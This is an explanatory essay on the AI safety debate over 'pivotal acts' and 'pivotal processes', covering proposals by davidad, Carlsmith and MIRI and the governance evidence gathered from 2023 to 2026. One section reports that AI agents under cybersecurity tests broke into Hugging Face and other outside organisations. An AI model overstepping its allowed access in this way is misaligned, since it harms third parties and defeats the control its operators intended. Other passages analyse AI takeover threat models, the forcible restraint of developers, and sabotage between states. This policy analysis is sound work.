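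The same reviewer reported that davidad had become a programme director at ARIA, a British government research funding agency, with $74 million to spend over four years. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has largely replaced the original draft. The reviewer was impressed by the coalition davidad had built but troubled that nobody had produced even a toy prototype. The reviewer also thought international coordination was a worse bottleneck than expected and doubted that the plan would be ready in time.

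### Who steers, and whether small steps add up

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, looked at the problem over a much longer period. They described how physics, then evolution, then culture became the best explanation of what happened in the world. For now, forces nobody deliberately chose, such as markets and international tensions, still have the most influence on events. This could change if major actors became good at steering events over long periods. AI might help them by improving foresight and coordination or by concentrating power. Those actors could then block any later force they disliked, so the change would probably be permanent.

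This describes something that might happen, for better or worse, and not a plan for ending the acute risk period. But it shows a limit to Critch's distinction. Even if many institutions made the world safe together, the one best at steering could still end up in permanent control. Soares's concern about who decides afterwards applies to pivotal processes as well as pivotal acts.

*AI for AI safety*, a March 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, came closer to the gradual approach that Kulveit had wanted. Carlsmith distinguished two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help developers build more capable AI. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help them make the next systems safe, judge the risks and hold back dangerous development. He wanted the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

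The best time for this would be what he called a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He proposed that developers try to reach it, stay there as long as possible and use their AI systems to do a great deal of safety work. His last step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that." He was not sure that such a period would exist or last.

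Carlsmith thought that the search for a single pivotal act could easily mislead people about what would make the world safe. A very large number of actions by many people and AI systems might be enough, even if none was dramatic. He suggested calling this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Carlsmith could accept Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts and still hope that many small actions would together be enough. Yudkowsky, however, also doubted that the world would cooperate.

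A comparison with life extension shows what the thousand actions would have to achieve. A reader of Critch's post on boundaries quoted Eli Tyre's suggestion that people could buy time or safety a little at a time. In the same way, nobody has to cure ageing all at once if medicine keeps adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Suppose humanity has *T* years before a catastrophe, and each year of work postpones it by *x* years. The time then runs out after

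*T*/(1 − *x*)

years if *x* is less than 1, and never if *x* is 1 or more. With *T* at 5, a value of 0.5 for *x* gives humanity 10 years and a value of 0.9 gives it 50. Small gains near the threshold therefore matter far more than they seem to.

The formula assumes that the work can keep up, and Tyre himself thought the idea depended on how fast AI improved. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within days, there may be no time to add anything. The reader who quoted him thought laboratories would respond better to a story in which dozens of organisations make important decisions during a gradual takeoff, but admitted that being persuasive doesn't make a story true.

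Carlsmith's approach allows for force. Among the ways AI might help restrain development, he listed chips that report how people use them, offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects, and, in the extreme case, military action. His list doesn't specify who would do these things, so this part of his plan could be anything from law enforcement to what Critch opposed in April 2022.

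### MIRI's support for a halt

MIRI, the institute that did most to popularise pivotal acts, now supports an internationally agreed halt to the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and according to *Book Review*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public might turn against AI if somebody made the case clearly and without hedging. As Carlsmith understands the leadership's view, unenhanced human researchers can't make enough progress on alignment, so humanity needs a long global pause while it finds ways to enhance them. Making people much smarter was already on Arbital's list of pivotal acts, so a halt that gave researchers time to do it could lead to a pivotal act in the strict sense without one developer attacking the others. MIRI's support for a halt doesn't show that it has accepted Critch's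 argument about the harm of planning a forcible act. If nobody can align an AGI, a laboratory can't safely use one to shut down its rivals, so even someone who thinks Critch was wrong about hiring, racing and fear has a reason to seek a halt.

### Comparing the plans

The table compares the three proposals for ending the danger or holding it off.

| Proposal | Who acts | What would end the danger | What people must agree on | Term used |
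|---|---|---|---|---|
| davidad | One AI system, on behalf of an international consortium | A pivotal process that the parties choose | Goals, computing limits and a pause by the laboratories | Pivotal process; "true pivotal act" in the later review |
| Carlsmith | Many developers, governments and AI systems | Many improvements that together keep AI safe | When to hold back AI development, and for how long | "Pivotal act by a thousand cuts" |
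| MIRI's halt | Governments | A solution to alignment, probably by enhanced researchers | A worldwide halt and its enforcement | International halt |

All three plans depend on restraining developers who would rather continue. Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse monitoring applies to davidad's computing limits and to a halt as much as to Critch's network. The question is least urgent for Carlsmith's plan, because some of its measures, such as better cybersecurity and faster vaccines, are useful even if other countries do nothing. But his plan also depends on restraint if safety work falls behind.

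davidad's is the only proposal of the three that gives an AI a specific decisive task, so people could at least test it against Bensinger's demand for a plan whose failing step others can find. For the same reason, it depends most heavily on getting one AI system right.

### What the terms mean now

By 2025, "pivotal act" had a working definition that differed from both the strict and the forcible sense. Carlsmith defined it as an action that drastically improves the situation in AI safety and that people use AI systems to perform. Arbital's definition didn't require AI, so it could include a law that prevented dangerous AI without any help from AI, which Carlsmith's would exclude. Carlsmith's definition doesn't mention a billion years, force or the number of actors. An AI that made most of the world's software secure would meet it, but might not meet Arbital's.

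Other writers use the term more loosely. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* mentions pivotal acts and Carlsmith's essay together as earlier, more general discussions of whether AI can help defenders more than attackers. LessWrong's page of posts about pivotal acts runs from the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky to an August 2025 post that offers "a better version" of the idea. It includes a question about bacteria that decompose metal, but neither of Critch's 2022 posts. People choose the entries by hand, so this may be an oversight, but a newcomer could read the whole list without learning that anyone had proposed an alternative.

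The term "pivotal process" remains in use mainly because of davidad. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) took its list of 13 problems from his and counted the research agendas that address each. It found 29 for the problem of AI systems that learn the wrong goals, four for making pivotal processes fair, one for the dangerous capabilities those processes require, and none for plans too complex for people to understand.

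The review also changed the meaning of Critch's term. It describes the problem of dangerous capabilities as one about "actions sufficient to prevent AI catastrophe", without saying who would take them, so a single laboratory melting every GPU would fit. The item on fairness adds a concern about concentrating power, which is closer to what Critch meant. In recent work, "pivotal process" may therefore mean either shared control or any plan sufficient to prevent a catastrophe.

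## 2023 to 2026: Evidence on the premises of the dispute

davidad, Carlsmith and MIRI all ended up with plans in which somebody has to restrain developers who would rather continue. In 2022 Critch's critics had found him least convincing on exactly this point. He expected influential outsiders to act once they saw what AI could do. He also expected that a developer who wanted to act alone would frighten its rivals into racing. Neither claim had much evidence behind it at the time. By December 2026 there was some for both, though none of it came from anything like an experiment.

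### Break-ins during tests

Critch had imagined companies deliberately demonstrating surprising capabilities to neutral outsiders, but in 2026 such demonstrations happened by accident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that had recently become real.

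The companies reacted by stopping some of their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, confirmed a wider one to Reuters. Axios reported that the wider inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

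This gives Critch only modest support. The companies themselves chose to pause, and they are the ones his outsiders were supposed to restrain. An inquiry shows that officials are paying attention, but not what they will do when it ends. A break-in is also easy to recognise as a danger. Wentworth argued in 2022 that the central problems in AI are the ones that are hard to notice, and the summer's events don't show how governments would respond to those.

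### Laws and orders

The US federal government has written few binding rules on AI. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes that the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, while several states impose their own requirements. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

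| Binding measure | When it applies | What it does | What a determined developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models, order them off the European market and impose fines | Train a model and use it elsewhere |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Publish a weak framework and keep training |
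| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Imposes similar duties on safety and reporting | The same |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits from 2028 | Requires a yearly independent audit of compliance | Train several models between audits |
| US export controls on Anthropic's newest models | June 2026, for a few weeks | Made Anthropic suspend access to the models | Keep training while it negotiates |

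These laws are evidence against the most pessimistic view of governments, that they would never pass binding rules. They are weaker evidence that demonstrations cause regulation. California passed its law in 2025 and New York had settled its own by the spring of 2026, so legislators in both states acted before the break-ins. Both cases look more like the process Critch described in 2020, in which a rule becomes easier to pass once companies can't call it impossible. Several large developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California began to require them.

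California's law was also never meant to stop anyone. As GovAI explains, it lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public bodies some means of checking what the companies claim. It is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because officials who act too early may entrench bad rules and officials who wait may act too late. Someone who thinks there is plenty of time will find this sensible, but to someone who expects one unsafe AGI to kill everyone, the law seems to document the danger without preventing it.

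Stricter rules appear to be technically possible. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But this doesn't address the critics of 2022, who mostly doubted that governments would want to impose such constraints.

The best evidence for Critch is the order against Anthropic in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make the company suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. So a government interfered with leading AI companies at short notice, using a law written for other purposes and without waiting for a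 catastrophe.

It also backed down within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. When one official can issue an order quickly, a company can persuade that official to withdraw it just as quickly. The episode also concerned who could use a finished model, and no government is yet known to have ordered a company to stop training one and kept that order in place for a year.

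### Promises and resistance

Most of the other responses are not legally binding. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter of July 2026, had no legal force either. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would go much further, with compulsory audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none has become law.

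Trump has openly resisted slowing AI down, saying in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He made the remark around the time of a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at which the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), his reason was that the United States might lose its lead if it added new guardrails.

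Voters may push the other way. After the November midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicted that AI would top the new Congress's agenda in January. The law firm noted that candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI. They campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A Congress elected on those worries might pass strict laws about them without restricting the training of more powerful systems. Public anger about AI therefore differs from the reaction Critch hoped for, although it may make officials more willing to listen.

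The talks with China are at an early stage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements of a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

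A channel for incidents could be useful in the emergencies Critch had in mind. If a rogue AI were running on computers in both countries, each government would need to learn quickly that the other had not launched an attack. But none of the reported commitments limits what either country may train, and the rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

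### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by then.

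He also wanted laws. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), his proposals included risk assessments before each new round of training, mandatory outside testing, and a regulator that could ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. One doubt about Critch's alternative in 2022 was that the economic pressure for AI would overwhelm any pressure to regulate it, but two of the companies under that economic pressure were now asking for regulation.

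Whether they meant it is harder to establish. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

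The delay is also small given how fast the work was moving. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all of the company's research had stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would have brought about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments had in fact continued.

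Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap also limits how long any company will wait voluntarily, because one with a three-month lead loses half of it in six weeks and falls behind after three months. Bensinger had objected in 2022 to delays that affect only careful projects, and a voluntary pause is a delay of that kind. Such a pause shows that a company will accept some disadvantage for safety, but not that it would let a competitor overtake it.

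### Whether anything would stop a determined project

Wentworth asked how a demonstration would lead governments to prevent dangerous AI jointly, and Yudkowsky asked what would happen to countries that refused. Neither claimed that governments would do nothing at all. No measure in force in December 2026 meets the standard their questions set. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but a project that builds an AGI for private use doesn't need European customers. State laws apply to developers that do business in those states. A voluntary accord restrains only companies that signed it and are still willing to follow it.

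In 2023 Yudkowsky answered his own earlier question about countries that refuse. He called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on advanced AI development and said its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives only its author's views, cites this as an early argument for monitoring AI development and interrupting it by force. Unlike Critch's network of pulse devices, Yudkowsky's proposal is specific about enforcement, but no government has adopted it.

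Critch can reply that regulation usually grows in stages, and that today's incident reports could later justify a ban. The evidence so far fits this view about as well as it fits the pessimists'. To use invented figures, if there was a 60 percent chance that governments would have got only this far by the end of 2026 given that they will stop dangerous projects in time, and a 70 percent chance given that they won't, then someone who began by giving them a 20 percent chance of succeeding should lower it to about 18 percent. The change is small because the 60 and 70 percent figures are close. A binding limit on training would have been stronger evidence for Critch's view, and a general repeal of the state laws after the break-ins would have been stronger evidence against it.

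### The founders' fear of one another

Critch's claim about racing concerns what people privately fear, which is usually hard to observe. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, made some of these fears public. In emails from 2016 and 2017, the founders discussed at length who might end up controlling AGI.

Musk was afraid of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was almost definitely no. He too seemed worried about Google developing it.

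By 2017 some of OpenAI's founders were afraid of Musk. Ilya Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the company structure under negotiation could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk said he didn't want that control, but they told him his behaviour in the negotiations suggested otherwise. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes the same email on the need to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself had feared Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, might create. Musk replied that this was the final straw. He resigned less than six months later and eventually started a competitor.

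This is probably about as close as private correspondence will come to showing the mechanism Critch described. People at a leading laboratory suspected others of wanting sole control, broke up over that suspicion, and afterwards ran competing companies. It also took little to provoke the fear. Musk was reacting to what he took to be DeepMind's philosophy, and nobody in the quoted passages accuses DeepMind of planning to sabotage its rivals' hardware.

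That last point complicates Critch's argument, though. If rivals fear a laboratory even when it has no plan for a pivotal act, giving up such plans will remove only part of the fear. The emails also don't show that this fear led anyone to skimp on safety, which is what makes racing dangerous. And they come from a lawsuit in which each side had reasons to make the other look power-hungry.

### Money as another cause

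The same emails also show a more ordinary reason to hurry. In correspondence that Fortune (2024) reported, the founders compared their funds with Google's and Facebook's spending. In a June 2017 update that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Academic laboratories could once compete because a large computer cluster couldn't speed up a single large experiment. Once clusters could do this, anyone who wanted to stay near the front of the field needed a lot of money, regardless of their opinion of Hassabis.

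Profit can do the work that Critch attributes to fear. Take the earlier example of two competing laboratories, with the same odds of winning and of disaster, in which each values its rival's safe success at *v*. Now add a private profit *m*, which a laboratory earns only if it wins safely. Against a careful rival, the expected values become

careful: 0.45(1 + *m*) + 0.45*v*

hurried: 0.525(1 + *m*) + 0.225*v*.

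Care is the better choice only if

*v* > (1 + *m*)/3.

When *m* is 2, *v* has to be above 1, not just one third. So a laboratory that likes and trusts its rival and, money aside, would be just as glad to see the rival succeed as to succeed itself still gains nothing by being careful. Promising never to attack anyone raises *v* but doesn't change *m*.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that even a company with good intentions adds to the competitive pressure. Anthropic competes at the frontier because it hopes to set a standard of responsible behaviour that others will copy, but this gives the others a reason to go faster too. The company's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

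Still, fear about who will build AI first has persisted. Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He was publicly explaining that he, a developer, will continue partly because of what someone else might do with control. This fits Critch's account of racing quite well, except that Amodei fears foreign governments rather than a laboratory planning a pivotal act.

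### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (formerly chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data) argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will fear that outcome enough to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The attacks could begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

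This is an argument about what states would do, not an observation of what they have done. If it is right, it helps Critch's case in one respect, because a laboratory planning to disable all its rivals would invite sabotage and so be less likely to succeed than the plan's supporters assume. But it also complicates his case. Critch expected frightened rivals to speed up, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten an attack, and a threat that works slows everyone down. Fear of a rival could therefore make AI development either faster or slower, depending on whether those who feel it can stop the rival.

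The MIRI essay doubts that they do. For deterrence to work, a state must be able to see when its rival crosses a forbidden line. Hendrycks suggested fully automated AI research as the line, and expected such research to take months to produce a superintelligence. The essay objects that this could happen much faster, and that models improve at research in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but without the inspections they would not know when the threat applied. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states will struggle to observe one another's progress reliably.

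Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If a two-year AI project lost 11 percent of its computers on the first day, never replaced them and slowed down in proportion, it would finish about three months late. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, though more slowly. A state that believed the winner would dominate the world might well accept a three-month delay. To deter it, its rivals would have to threaten something much worse than damage to the project, which would carry a greater risk of war.

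A laboratory that hopes to end the danger by destroying hardware faces the same difficulty. If governments with armies and spy agencies can only slow each other down, a single company would need an extraordinarily capable AI to do better. Yudkowsky had always said this, but it makes the easier versions of the plan look hopeless.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether anyone likes it or not, because no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They think the useful question is how to make that impulse stable, while others want to weaken it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame the race on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage, and recommend making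 the United States resilient enough to survive the transition. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends mutual restraint, which is closer to what Critch wanted.

The expectation of a decisive lead may be mistaken. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, so the competition has no finish line and a lead brings little. If so, no party would have long to dominate the others or carry out a pivotal act against them. But a false belief in a decisive lead would make people race just as a true one would, until somebody corrected it.

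There is also still little evidence of sabotage between states. The MIRI essay ends with the question of why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or attacks meant to stop AI progress. Perhaps governments don't yet believe that AGI will determine which states dominate others, in which case their behaviour so far is weak evidence of what they will do once they believe it. Or perhaps some governments have already started sabotaging AI progress and have kept it secret.
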